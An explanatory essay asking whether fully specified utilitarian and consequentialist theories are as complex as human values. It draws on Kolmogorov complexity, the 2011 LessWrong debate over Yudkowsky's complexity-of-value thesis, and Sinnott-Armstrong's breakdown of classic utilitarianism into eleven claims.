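# Are utilitarian and other consequentialist theories as complex as human values?

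## The question and where it comes from

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed its classic form between 1789 and 1907. Utilitarianism has a reputation for simplicity, and its best-known version can be stated in two words, "maximise pleasure". Chris Heathwood's *Monism and Pluralism about Value* (2015) classes Mill as a monist about moral obligation, someone who derives every duty from a single principle.

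Lists of what people value are much longer. LessWrong Wiki, the reference pages of an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, reproduces one by the philosopher William Frankena. Pleasure takes up one of its eighteen entries, and the others include health, truth, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, self-expression, freedom, security, adventure and a good reputation. The list ends in "etc.", so it may leave out a good deal.

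Wanting nothing but pleasure in the world seems far simpler than having an ordinary person's values, partly because "maximise pleasure" is an incomplete theory. It doesn't settle whether a mouse's pleasure counts, whether ten mildly happy people are better than one ecstatic one, or how much to give up for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous amount of pleasure. A theory that ranks every outcome has to answer all of these questions, and the answers may add a lot of complexity, so it's much less obvious that the complete theory would still be simpler than what people value.

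### The basic terms

Consequentialism is the view that what is right depends only on consequences. Suppose someone promises to feed a neighbour's cat and then doesn't. For a consequentialist, breaking the promise is wrong only because of its effects, such as the hungry cat and the upset neighbour. The view is broad enough to include the theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*. So a consequentialist also needs a theory of the good, which explains what makes one outcome better than another. *Consequentialism* (2020), an entry in a Wiley reference work on ethics, distinguishes three major theories of the good.

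Utilitarianism is the kind of consequentialism that counts only well-being, counts everyone's impartially, and aggregates it. The classic version adds it up. Suppose a policy gives ten people one unit of well-being each and takes fifteen units from an eleventh. Most people gain, but the total falls by five, so a classic utilitarian rejects the policy. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misleading.

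Hedonism is the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. Bentham concluded that push-pin, a simple game, is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. The classic utilitarians were hedonists, but utilitarians don't have to be. Preference utilitarians, for instance, measure well-being by how far people get what they want, whether or not they enjoy it.

A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Despite the name, having a utility function doesn't make an agent a utilitarian. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose utility function is the number of paperclips. Like a utilitarian, it maximises, but it isn't utilitarian because it gives no weight to anyone's well-being.

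A list of valued things isn't a utility function either, because it doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose world A scores 9 for freedom and 1 for happiness, and world B scores 4 for each. Someone who adds up the scores prefers A, by 10 to 8, while someone who judges a world by its lowest score prefers B, by 4 to 1, even though both people value the same two things. Frankena's list has no weights and no rule for combining its entries, and adding them would make it longer still.

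A pleasure maximiser is an agent whose only goal is to create as much pleasure as possible. If it could use the same resources to support either a city of people with jobs, friends and middling moods or rows of sleepers in constant bliss, it would choose the sleepers. A human who believes in hedonistic utilitarianism may argue for the same goal, but she also gets bored, loves her children more than strangers, and would probably hesitate to choose the sleepers.

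A person can try to resolve that hesitation by seeking reflective equilibrium, the state she reaches by adjusting her general principles and her particular judgements until they agree. For example, someone might believe that only pleasure matters, but also think it would be a mistake to spend her life in Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that supplies convincing illusions of friendship and success. She can give up the principle, change her mind about the machine, or look for an account of pleasure on which illusions don't count. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes this process as fitting a curve to one's intuitions, and notes that ethicists differ in how much accuracy they will trade for a simpler principle. Two people with the same intuitions could therefore end up with values of quite different complexity.

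### The complexity of value thesis

Complexity of value is the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, that no short computer program could specify them) and don't reduce to a few simple rules. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* pairs it with fragility of value, the thesis that leaving out a small part of human values would lose most of what people value. It compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't reach someone who is 90% like your friend. Similarly, a future that respected every human value except novelty might consist of people replaying one optimal experience forever.

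Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the best-known argument for the thesis in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. "Godshatter" is his word for the many separate desires that evolution left in humans. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but the organisms themselves knew nothing about genes. They had drives for food, company, status and other things, and each drive had helped their ancestors to reproduce. People still have these drives and want those things for their own sake. Given that history, there's no particular reason to expect the drives to reduce to a single one.

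The thesis mattered to Yudkowsky because of what it implies for machines. Many people in this debate already accepted that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, even making paperclips, but this doesn't imply that a good goal is hard to write. *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky's entry on the explanatory website Arbital, last updated in 2016, raises the possibility that doing the right thing takes scarcely more code than making diamonds. If so, programmers might simply write that code, and the existence of bad goals wouldn't be much of a worry. The complexity of value thesis rules out this easy solution. According to the entry, if a machine can't get more information from humans once it is built, its preferences have to contain a large amount of data, and a machine that directly wanted something simple wouldn't act in an acceptable way.

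Hedonistic utilitarianism is the obvious challenge to the claim that no short goal would be safe to give a machine. Many serious philosophers have thought that pleasure is all that matters, and pleasure looks simple. If they are right and pleasure really is simple, then maximizing pleasure would be a short goal that is safe to give a machine.

### The 2011 exchange on LessWrong

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked mostly in cryptography, had been questioning the thesis for some time. In January 2010 he published *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, which argued that complex values needn't lead to a complex future. His reason was that most of the things people value don't scale with the available resources, so the few that do might come to dominate. A commenter on the post noticed that people's views on the complexity of value tend to correlate with their views on what morality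 is. If value depends on the characteristics of human beings, it can easily inherit their complexity. Moral realism, on which moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, fits better with simple values.

Dai challenged the thesis itself in *What's wrong with simplicity of value?*, which the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates to 27 July 2011. Another LessWrong author, Yvain, had recently written a series of posts that suggested a distinction between the values people appear to have and the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium. Dai agreed that the apparent values are complex. But he thought that many of them could be mere habits of behaviour that people would drop after enough thought, and that the story about evolution doesn't show that the remaining values must be complex too. He asked defenders of the thesis for their reasons, and whether people with a strong intuition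 that values should be simple could correctly believe that their own values are simple.

The early replies mostly defended the view that human values are complex. One commenter asked whether Dai would really discard boredom, or sympathy for other people, and Dai answered that he might. Another argued that brains hold a great deal of data, and that expecting all of it to reduce to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai replied that some of the data is plainly irrelevant to values, such as a Tourette sufferer's tendency to curse at random, so the argument must also show that much of the rest is relevant.

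In another exchange, a commenter argued that a machine that fetches a cheeseburger on request must know not to kill the neighbour's dog for the meat, and so must know a lot about people. As a shortcut, Dai suggested a utility function that penalises anything consequential that crosses some geographical boundary, unless it's a cheeseburger. This is less simple than it sounds, since somebody still has to define "consequential". Dai's better point was that what he really wanted might be less complex than the instructions for solving one practical problem while leaving the rest of the world alone. If so, we can learn little about the complexity of values from the difficulty of the cheeseburger task.

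A commenter then wrote that consequentialist theories, including utilitarian ones, are considered some of the simplest, yet they vary along many separate dimensions, and changing just one of these "leads to dramatically different preferences". For example, the theories can differ on how to count individuals and experiences when minds can have duplicates, what counts as a pleasure, pain or preference, how to handle infinities, and whether to use total well-being, average well-being or something more complicated.

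Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, had already discussed the "free variables" of consequentialism, settings on which people's intuitions conflict. They were responding to researchers who had proposed consequentialist theories as organising principles for artificial moral agents. They worried partly that a machine would follow such a theory differently from a human who professes it. The 2011 comment added an argument from these free variables about the complexity of human values. The commenter wrote only briefly and didn't work through any of the four examples, so they asserted "dramatically" without demonstrating it.

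The replier said the argument sounded as if human values are complex because all values are complex. That doesn't prove that human values are *much more* complex than a pleasure maximiser's, which the replier took to be part of the godshatter idea. This objection seems right. Yudkowsky's story about evolution is meant to explain something special about creatures with our history, and showing that a machine without that history would also have complex values doesn't support it. The replier conceded that the argument might well be enough to show that people are unlikely to get values right by writing them into a machine by hand or by letting them emerge at random.

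The first commenter accepted the description, replying, "Yes, I'm more confident of this than of the godshatter thesis," but still thought it fairly likely that much of the complexity of human desires would survive reflection. The desires for varied experiences or for the protection of loved ones, for example, seemed "not much more arbitrary" than any hedonism specific enough to answer all those questions, so either both or neither would probably survive reflection. This argument shifts from complexity to arbitrariness, which is a different property. The outcome of a coin toss is completely arbitrary, but it can be recorded in one bit. Similarly, hedonism could contain several arbitrary choices and still be far shorter than a full account of what people want.

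In a side argument, one participant proposed that someone who expects her reflective values to turn out to be some form of utilitarianism might do better to work out exactly which form than to pursue coherent extrapolated volition. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. The objection was that utilitarians, though numerous, had made little progress in sixty years. They still had no theory precise enough to put into code, or to identify pleasures in the physical world or compare infinitely large ones. The reply was that hardly anyone had had a reason to try until recently, and that science might help identify pleasure and pain. Argument alone could not settle the disagreement, because it depends on the results of future research.

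### Three claims that come apart

The participants moved between three different claims, and it's possible to accept some of them and reject others. Two terms help in stating them. A choice dimension is a question that a theory must answer before it can rank outcomes, and which its other answers leave open. Total or average well-being is one such question. A fully specified theory settles every choice dimension, so that it ranks any two options without further judgement. The claims are:

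1. Fully specified consequentialist theories are complex.
2. Human values are no more complex than those theories.
3. Nobody can safely write down either of them by hand.

There is decent support for the view that a utilitarian theory involves many choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, and concludes that the theory is more complex than it might appear. But the number of choices is a poor guide to complexity. If the terms in the questions are already clear, the answers to ten yes-or-no questions take only ten binary digits to write down. If a fully specified utilitarian theory is complex, most of the complexity is probably in the answers to one or two hard questions, such as which physical processes are pleasures and how intense each one is.

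The comparison with human values is harder to defend, because people value pleasure too. *Alan Carter on the Complexity of Value*, another LessWrong post, says that only some of our values are about happiness and suffering, and that others are about freedom, challenge, friendship and novelty. A full description of human values would presumably have to define pleasure, as the hedonist must, and also cover the rest of Frankena's list and the weights between its entries. Read strictly, the claim that human values are no more complex therefore looks false for the values people have now. A weaker version might hold if defining pleasure takes so much work that everything else adds little by comparison, or if reflection would remove most of the list, as Dai suspected.

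Writing values by hand can be dangerous even if both theories are short. Suppose a programmer has to settle ten yes-or-no choices and has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. Her chance of getting all ten right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so she will probably make at least one mistake even if the theory has a very short description. Whether that makes the theory unsafe depends on how much harm a mistake does. An encyclopedia is enormously long, but a few errors in it do little harm. A 35% chance of getting everything right could be acceptable if one wrong answer about averages or infinities only slightly changed the ranking of outcomes, but not if it reversed the ranking.

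## Ways of measuring how complex a set of values is

A set of values can be complex in at least five different ways:

- It may have many basic principles.
- It may have many free parameters, which are settings such as how many minutes of pleasure make up for a minute of pain.
- It may have high Kolmogorov complexity, so that even the shortest computer program for it is long.
- People may be very unsure what the values are, even if the right answer is short.
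- Someone who acted on the values might create a complicated world.

The complexity of value thesis is about Kolmogorov complexity, but people often argue about it using evidence that concerns one of the other four measures.

### Principles and parameters

Counting principles is an easy but poor way to measure complexity, because anyone can merge two principles into one or split one into several. "Maximise the weighted total of the eighteen goods on Frankena's list" is a single principle, so by this measure Frankena's list could count as simpler than the eleven claims of classic utilitarianism.

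A similar trick can hide free parameters. Someone can pack two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536, and anyone who knows the trick can recover both. Parameters also differ in how much information they hold. A yes-or-no setting holds one bit (a single binary digit), and a number between 0 and 1 with ten decimal places holds about 33 bits. A parameter whose possible settings are complete definitions of pleasure could hold millions of bits, so a theory with only that parameter could easily be more complex than a theory with a hundred yes-or-no settings.

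### Kolmogorov complexity

These tricks don't affect Kolmogorov complexity, since merging two sentences or alternating the digits of two numbers doesn't remove any information. The standard textbook, *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (Li and Vitányi, 2008), defines the information in a string of digits, or its Kolmogorov complexity, as the length of the shortest program that produces the string without any input and then stops. A row of 10,000 ones has very low complexity because a one-line loop can print it, and the number 10,000 takes only 14 bits to write in binary. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants. The results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

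The definition for strings of digits has to be extended to cover moral theories. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) extends it to functions by defining a function's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes its value for any input, to any precision the user requests. We can treat a fully specified theory as a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number for how good that outcome is. For hedonistic utilitarianism, the number would be total pleasure minus total pain.

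This makes the format of the input important. If the input is a spreadsheet with one column for everyone's pleasure and another for everyone's pain, the hedonist's program only has to do some addition and can be very short. If the input lists the positions of all the particles in the world, the program must first find the minds and work out what they feel. The second format is the better test of how much a theory has to specify, because whoever filled in the spreadsheet has already done the hard work of finding the minds and measuring their feelings.

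Grünwald and Vitányi prove that no program can take an arbitrary string and return its Kolmogorov complexity, so we have no general method for calculating these lengths. We can show that something is simple by producing a short program for it, but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists. In *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, Li and Vitányi (1990) find it curious that almost all strings are random and yet we can't effectively prove that they are. Someone who thinks that human values are simple could therefore, in principle, win the debate by writing a short theory that people accept after reflection, while someone who thinks they are complex can point to a long record of failed attempts but can't expect to prove that every future attempt will fail.

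### How much the choice of language matters

The length of a program also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose languages, the Kolmogorov complexities of an object differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on the object. In symbols, |K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

Grünwald and Vitányi use Lisp and Java to prove that the choice of language changes a string's complexity by at most a fixed amount. A Lisp programmer can write a translator from Java to Lisp and put it in front of the shortest Java program that prints a string, and the combination will print the same string. So the string's complexity in Lisp is at most its complexity in Java plus the length of the translator, which is the same however long the string is. A translator in the other direction gives the corresponding limit on the string's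 complexity in Java.

The constant hardly matters for very long strings. If the translator is a million bits long and the string's complexity is a trillion bits, the choice of language changes the answer by at most one part in a million. But we only want to compare two or three sets of values, and the constant could be larger than the complexity of any of them. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore call it "not very meaningful" to say only that an object has a complexity of so many bits.

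The word "pleasure" shows how serious this can be. Suppose that defining pleasure in terms of particles takes a million bits, and that everything else people value takes another three million, even with the definition of pleasure to hand. (These figures are invented.) Now compare a language that can only talk about particles with one that also has a ten-bit word for pleasure, ignoring the few bits it takes to say "maximise":

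| Language | Pleasure maximiser | Human values | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles only | 1,000,000 bits | 4,000,000 bits | 3,000,000 bits | 4 |
| Particles and a word for pleasure | 10 bits | 3,000,010 bits | 3,000,000 bits | 300,001 |

The theorem holds, since neither description gets shorter by more than the million bits it takes to define the new word. The difference in length stays the same, but the ratio rises from 4 to about 300,000. Whether human values are "much more complex" than a pleasure maximiser's may therefore depend on whether we use the difference or the ratio. A language with a ten-bit word for everything humans value and no word for pleasure would make human values the simpler of the two.

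English has a short word for pleasure because its speakers already have brains that recognise pleasure. Arbital's *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property* similarly argues that goodness may feel like a simple quantity that is either high or low, even though the boundary between good and bad things is very intricate. So the feeling that pleasure is simple is weak evidence that it has a short definition.

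The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it when given another object as input. A program that specifies "maximise pleasure" may well be short if it is given a complete human brain as input. But a program for "do what this person values" might then be short too, since the brain contains the information about both. A fair comparison should give both sets of values the same help, but hedonism often gets more. People tend to state hedonism in English, relying on the listener's brain to supply the definition of pleasure, and then ask for human values to be spelled out in full.

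### Counting choices and counting definitions

The 2011 argument that consequentialist theories are complex relied on how many choices it takes to specify one, but these choices add very few bits. Eleven yes-or-no choices take 11 bits and allow at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 theories. Twenty choices with five options each allow about 95 trillion theories, but picking one takes only about 46 bits, less than the storage for six typed letters. A theory would need about 430,000 five-way choices to reach a million bits.

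Of course, the bits that pick an option are useless without the options themselves. Li and Vitányi describe a standard way of specifying an object, as a piece of text with some blanks in it followed by a list of what to put in the blanks. We can describe a moral theory like this too. Call the text a menu: it contains every choice dimension, a full definition of each option, and the rules for combining them into a theory. Then

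K(theory) ≤ K(menu) + log₂(number of theories on the menu) + constant,

where the constant covers the instructions for reading the two parts together. The number of choice dimensions affects only the second term, apart from the few words it takes to list each question. If one of the options is a million-bit definition of pleasure, the million bits are in the first term.

The formula gives only an upper limit, which can be much too high. Suppose the menu has five unrelated definitions of pleasure, each a million bits long, and eleven yes-or-no choices that take very little text. The menu is about five million bits long, and picking one of its 10,240 theories takes about 13 more. But each theory needs only one definition, so we could write it out separately in little more than a million bits. The menu might also include the theory that all outcomes are equally good, which is shorter still.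 Li and Vitányi give a more extreme example, the set of all strings of 9,999,999,999,999,999 binary digits. Picking out a typical member takes that many bits, but the member made up entirely of ones takes only about 55.

A large number of alternatives implies that most of them have some minimum complexity, because there are too few short programs to specify them all. If there are 95 trillion theories, specifying most of them takes roughly 46 bits or more. That lower limit is far too small to support the claim that utilitarian theories are complex in the way human values are supposed to be.

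### Simple values that nobody knows

One participant in the 2011 exchange argued that if values are simple but we don't know it, our state of knowledge about them still isn't simple, and that we would be passing this state of knowledge on to a machine.

Uncertainty about the right answer can take far more bits to write down than the answer itself. Someone who is unsure which of 2,048 theories is correct may think some of them much likelier than others. Recording her opinion in full would take 2,047 probabilities, since the last one follows from the rest. At ten bits each, that is more than 20,000 bits, while naming the correct theory takes only 11. But if another person thinks all the theories are equally likely, that short statement describes her uncertainty completely.

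Uncertainty about values matters a great deal to anyone who wants to write them down by hand, even if their description is short. A four-digit combination for a safe holds only about 13 bits, but a burglar who doesn't know it can't open the safe. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's Arbital entry argued that the important question is whether we're confident enough to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of what we want. The reader thought we would be nowhere near that confident even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible.

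Uncertainty about values isn't evidence that the values themselves are complex, just as a safe's combination isn't any longer because a burglar doesn't know it. Someone who replies to "human values may be simple" with "we don't know which simple values they are" has changed the subject from what people value to what we can safely do about it.

The length of the right answer can still affect our plans before we know the answer itself. Dai replied that if the answer is simple, someone might find it within a few decades and write it directly into a machine, while a truly complex answer would rule this out. I think he was right that the two cases call for different plans, but a short answer could be very hard to find. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and we have no way to confirm that a moral theory is right, as a safe door confirms the right combination by opening.

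### Complex values and complex worlds

The complexity of a set of values is also different from the complexity of the world it would lead to. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Dai imagined an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants, more than anything else, to fill the universe with orgasmium, an imaginary substance that feels as much pleasure as possible. While this is out of reach, he behaves like an ordinary person and cares about things like his friends and his work. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent machine, it fills the universe with orgasmium. His values are as complex as any human's, but they lead to a rather simple future.

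Dai added that simple values don't necessarily lead to simple outcomes either. One commenter gave the example of the game of Go, where the simple goal of winning has led people to write very elaborate programs. Another replied that this confuses looking complicated with having high Kolmogorov complexity. If there is a finite list of possible outcomes, a program can go through the list, score each outcome with the utility function and print the first one with the highest score. So

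K(best outcome) ≤ K(list of outcomes) + K(utility function) + constant.

If a list of possible outcomes and a utility function both have short descriptions, so does the best outcome on the list, however intricate it looks. This seems correct, but it applies only to an ideal search through such a list. A real agent starts in a particular galaxy, with billions of stars in particular places, and what it builds will depend on these details. The finished world could therefore contain a lot of information that was not in the agent's goal.

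The repetitiveness of the world a pleasure maximiser would create is a poor guide to how simple its goal is. If that world were full of identical blissful sleepers, describing one sleeper's brain might take an enormous number of bits, and describing a billion copies would take only about 30 more, to say how many there are. The goal also has to specify what makes a brain blissful, and repetition doesn't shorten that specification.

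Dai thought that humans may be a bit like the alien, with only a few values that scale with resources. If so, a machine with just those few values could give us almost everything we want, provided that the total value of a world is the sum of its parts. Suppose that freedom is worth at most 10 points, while pleasure could reach a million. If the points are added, a world of pleasure without freedom loses only 10 out of 1,000,010, but if they are multiplied, it scores zero. A short goal could therefore be a very good substitute for complex values or a worthless one, depending on how the values combine.

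### Three parts of the complexity thesis

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry divides the case for complexity of value into three claims:

1. Intrinsic complexity: what we want a machine to achieve involves many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates.
2. Incompressibility: attempts to reduce these facts to a simple principle fail, and no simple instruction will happen to produce very good outcomes.
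3. Fragility: a specification with a small part missing produces far less value than the full one.

He illustrates intrinsic complexity with someone who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a convincing simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the machine asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer contains something that the machine couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones. To illustrate fragility, he imagines a definition of worthwhile happiness that takes 1,000 bytes. A machine with only 950 of them might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it, if, for example, the missing 50 said that someone must be conscious to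 enjoy it all.

The first two claims overlap, because if no simple rule generates the facts, nobody can reduce them to one. Incompressibility adds a claim about outcomes, which is separate because a simple instruction could lead to a very good world without capturing everything we value, as in Dai's additive case. Fragility is independent of length. A ten-bit theory could be fragile if changing any bit ruined it, and a million-bit theory could be robust if most of its bits concerned small matters of taste.

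Yudkowsky's thesis also differs from a strict claim about Kolmogorov complexity, which ignores how long a program takes to run. He considers whether a simple machine with perhaps 100 internal states could identify our values by re-running evolutionary histories until it found a species similar to humanity. Such a machine takes only about 1,700 bits to write down if it uses two symbols, much less than the 8,000 bits in his example of worthwhile happiness. If it existed, human values would have low Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and destroy a hundred billion intelligent species. He also excludes indirect instructions such as coherent extrapolated volition, which specify how a machine should find out what people want. His thesis is that no short, direct statement of a goal that people could know to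 be right and could acceptably use would achieve enough of what we value.

### Are values like random strings?

Yudkowsky expects simple principles to fail mainly because of a counting argument. Whatever method we use, most strings of 1,000 bytes don't compress. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 of them compress to 990 bytes, let alone to ten.

There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, but only 255 strings of seven bits or fewer, including the empty one. Each of these shorter strings can be the program for at most one string, so we can shorten fewer than a quarter of the ten-bit strings by three bits or more. In general, we can shorten fewer than 2^(1−k) of the strings of any given length by k bits or more. Ten bytes is 80 bits, so the fraction we can shorten by that much is below 2^(−79), or about 1 in 600 billion trillion. Yudkowsky's figure is correct but far looser than necessary, and would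 be about right for a saving of ten *bits*.

However, the argument is about strings picked at random, with every string equally likely, and values probably don't resemble these. Most files people care about aren't random, and programs such as gzip routinely shorten them. If the 1,000 bytes are the shortest possible specification of worthwhile happiness, they can't be compressed, but this assumes what the argument was meant to show. If they are just the first specification someone managed to write, they are more like an ordinary document, and there may well be a shorter version.

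A participant in the 2011 exchange similarly objected to treating simplicity as rare. Much of mathematics tends to be simple, so a defender of complexity has to argue that minds are not. The usual argument is that evolution assembled human drives through a long series of accidents, and accidents generally don't compress. This argument has some force, and it doesn't require values to be perfectly random, since a specification that shrank from 1,000 bytes to 500 would still be much too long to count as a simple principle.

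But Yudkowsky's own entry describes human reasoning as something that evolved and does have a simple core. Natural selection shaped it to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and people later used it to discover general relativity. He explains this by saying that finding the truth reduces, at least ideally, to a few simple ideas, such as preferring simpler hypotheses and updating on evidence. So a messy evolutionary history doesn't rule out a short underlying principle.

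He thinks that values are different because they have no such core. One reason to agree is that accurate beliefs help any animal survive, since one that is wrong about snakes could die. There's no obvious similar pressure that would have pushed our many desires towards a single standard of what is good. A moral realist may think that such a standard exists and that we can discover it by reasoning, even though evolution didn't select for it. LessWrong Wiki also allows that only some of our values may matter morally, and that these form a manageable subset. The counting argument can't rule out either view, because both deny that the correct values are a typical sample of everything evolution left in us.

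## The choices inside a utilitarian theory

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism*, understanding the principle "do what produces the best consequences" requires knowing at least what is good, whose good counts, and whether an act's actual or foreseeable consequences make it right. In an example by the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, someone in 1938 rescues a drowning man who turns out to be Adolf Hitler. The rescue was wrong if actual consequences matter, but right if foreseeable ones do, since the rescuer could not have known what would follow.

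### Eleven claims

The eleven claims in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Consequentialism*, by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, make finer distinctions. This table gives a rival to each claim and a case in which the two conflict. About half of the cases are Sinnott-Armstrong's.

| Classic claim | Rival | A case where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consequentialism: only consequences matter | The past, or the nature of the act, matters too | Breaking a promise to a dead friend would make the living slightly happier |
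| 2. Actual: only what really happens matters | What was foreseeable or likely matters | Alice buys a runaway a bus ticket home, and the bus has a freak accident |
| 3. Direct: only the act's own consequences matter | The consequences of a general rule, or of the agent's motive, matter | One person walks across a new lawn, which would die if everyone did |
| 4. Evaluative: only the value of the consequences matters | Some other feature of them matters | An act adds goats to Texas and does no good to anyone, including the goats |
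| 5. Hedonism: only pleasure and pain matter | Knowledge, freedom or life has value too | A discovery about a distant galaxy gives nobody any pleasure |
| 6. Maximising: only the best is right | Good enough is right | A donor saves nine lives when she could have saved ten |
| 7. Aggregative: the value of an outcome depends on the values of its parts | We must rank whole outcomes directly | Punishment hurts a criminal, but the crime without the punishment may be worse |
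| 8. Total: the sum of good matters | The average per person matters | Without free contraceptives there are more people, all worse off, but more total happiness |
| 9. Universal: everyone counts | Only some people count, such as the agent's own society | A dam helps one country's farmers and ruins more farms across the border |
| 10. Equal consideration: equal benefits count equally | Benefits to the worse off count more | A drug would help a healthy person slightly more than someone in constant pain |
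| 11. Agent-neutral: the ranking is the same from everyone's perspective | The ranking depends on who is acting | Someone could kill one person to stop a stranger from killing two |

Sinnott-Armstrong says we could subdivide the claims further, so the number eleven is not special. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves divides the textbook theory into only three parts: hedonism, adding up well-being, and maximising.

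Some of the claims have several rivals. Sinnott-Armstrong describes a family that illustrates this for claim 2. Bob feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he isn't paying attention. His wife Carol notices that the meat is rotten, but serves it anyway and hopes for the best. Their son Don, who is too young to know that rotten meat is dangerous, gives it to his sister. In each case someone falls ill. Adding Alice and her bus ticket gives four cases, and five standards disagree about who did wrong:

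| What matters | Who acted wrongly |
|---|---|
| Intended consequences | Nobody |
| Foreseen consequences | Carol |
| Foreseeable consequences | Carol and Bob |
| Likely consequences | Carol, Bob and Don |
| Actual consequences | Carol, Bob, Don and Alice |

### How independent the claims are

Sinnott-Armstrong regards most pairs of the claims as logically independent, but this doesn't guarantee that all 2,048 combinations of answers are coherent. For example, the choice between total and average only arises if we aggregate value. Someone who ranks whole worlds without looking at the values of their parts has no total to maximise. Claims 7 and 8 therefore allow three combinations rather than four, which already reduces the number to 1,536.

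There are more dependencies if we read the definitions literally. Claims 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all say that rightness depends *only* on something about the consequences, so each of them implies claim 1. Claims 6 and 8 also imply claim 4, because "the best" and "total net good" are about value. We can count what remains:

- Someone who rejects claim 1 must also reject 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. She can still accept or reject 7, which gives 2 combinations.
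- Someone who accepts claim 1 has 4 ways to answer claims 2 and 3. If she rejects claim 4, she must reject 6 and 8, and has 2 ways to answer 7. If she accepts claim 4, she has 2 ways to answer 6 and 3 ways to answer 7 and 8 together, which makes 6. That gives 4 × (2 + 6) = 32 combinations.
- Claims 5, 9, 10 and 11 remain open in every case, which multiplies the number by 16.

The result is (2 + 32) × 16 = 544 combinations, about a quarter of 2,048. Sinnott-Armstrong's "most pairs" is still accurate, since on this reading only 8 of the 55 pairs are dependent. Picking one of 544 theories takes about 9 bits instead of 11, which is a small difference. The extra rivals raise the number of combinations again, and some of them come in unlimited versions. For instance, a view that gives more weight to the worse off could set the extra weight at any number.

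Logical independence is also weaker evidence of complexity than it might seem. "Is even" and "is greater than three" are independent properties of a number, yet both follow from "is four". Similarly, a utilitarian could say that she began with a single idea, such as that everyone's happiness matters equally and nothing else matters, and found that most of the eleven claims followed from it. If so, the table would list her theory's implications, and its length would be poor evidence of the theory's length.

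### Sidgwick's open questions

Henry Sidgwick complained that people used "utilitarianism" for several distinct theories with "no necessary connexion" between them. In *Methods of Ethics*, he then went through the questions that the greatest-happiness principle leaves unclear and tried to answer each from the principle itself. His attempt is a good test of how much a single principle can settle.

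Sidgwick began by assuming that we can compare all pleasures and pains on one scale, with a pain cancelling out an equal amount of pleasure. He thought the notion of maximum happiness involved this assumption, because trying to maximise a sum of things that can't be compared would be a "mathematical absurdity". His argument shows that the principle needs such a scale, but doesn't provide one. Sinnott-Armstrong points out that pleasure isn't just the absence of pain, and that people sometimes feel both at once, so the hedonist has to measure both and decide how much pleasure outweighs a given amount of pain.

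The next question was whose happiness counts. Sidgwick agreed with Bentham and Mill that animals count, since it seems "arbitrary and unreasonable" to leave out any sentient being's pleasure. He also thought future people count as much as present ones, because when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". The only difference is that our effects on them are less certain. These answers do seem to follow from taking everyone's happiness seriously, once we know which beings can feel anything.

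Population size was harder. Sidgwick wrote that many utilitarians had overlooked what to do when a larger population would be less happy on average. There are three main views:

- On the **total view**, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being.
- On the **average view**, it has the most well-being per person.
- On a **critical-level view**, each life adds its well-being minus some fixed amount, the critical level, and the best outcome has the largest sum of these differences.

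Suppose ten people could each have a well-being of 10, or twenty people could each have 6. The total view favours the larger population, by 120 to 100, and the average view favours the smaller one, by 10 to 6. With a critical level of 3, the smaller population is better, by 70 to 60, but with a critical level of 1, the larger one is better, by 100 to 90. A critical-level view is therefore incomplete until someone chooses the level, and the total view is the special case in which the level is zero.

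Sidgwick chose the total view. He argued that if the goal is happiness on the whole, we should weigh what the extra people gain against what everyone else loses, and let the population grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible. The argument is valid, but it assumes that the goal is happiness on the whole. Someone who starts from the equally natural idea that people should be as happy as possible could easily arrive at the average view, which, according to Sidgwick, economists of the school of Malthus often assumed. The choice between the total and average views therefore depends on which of these two similar ideas we start from.

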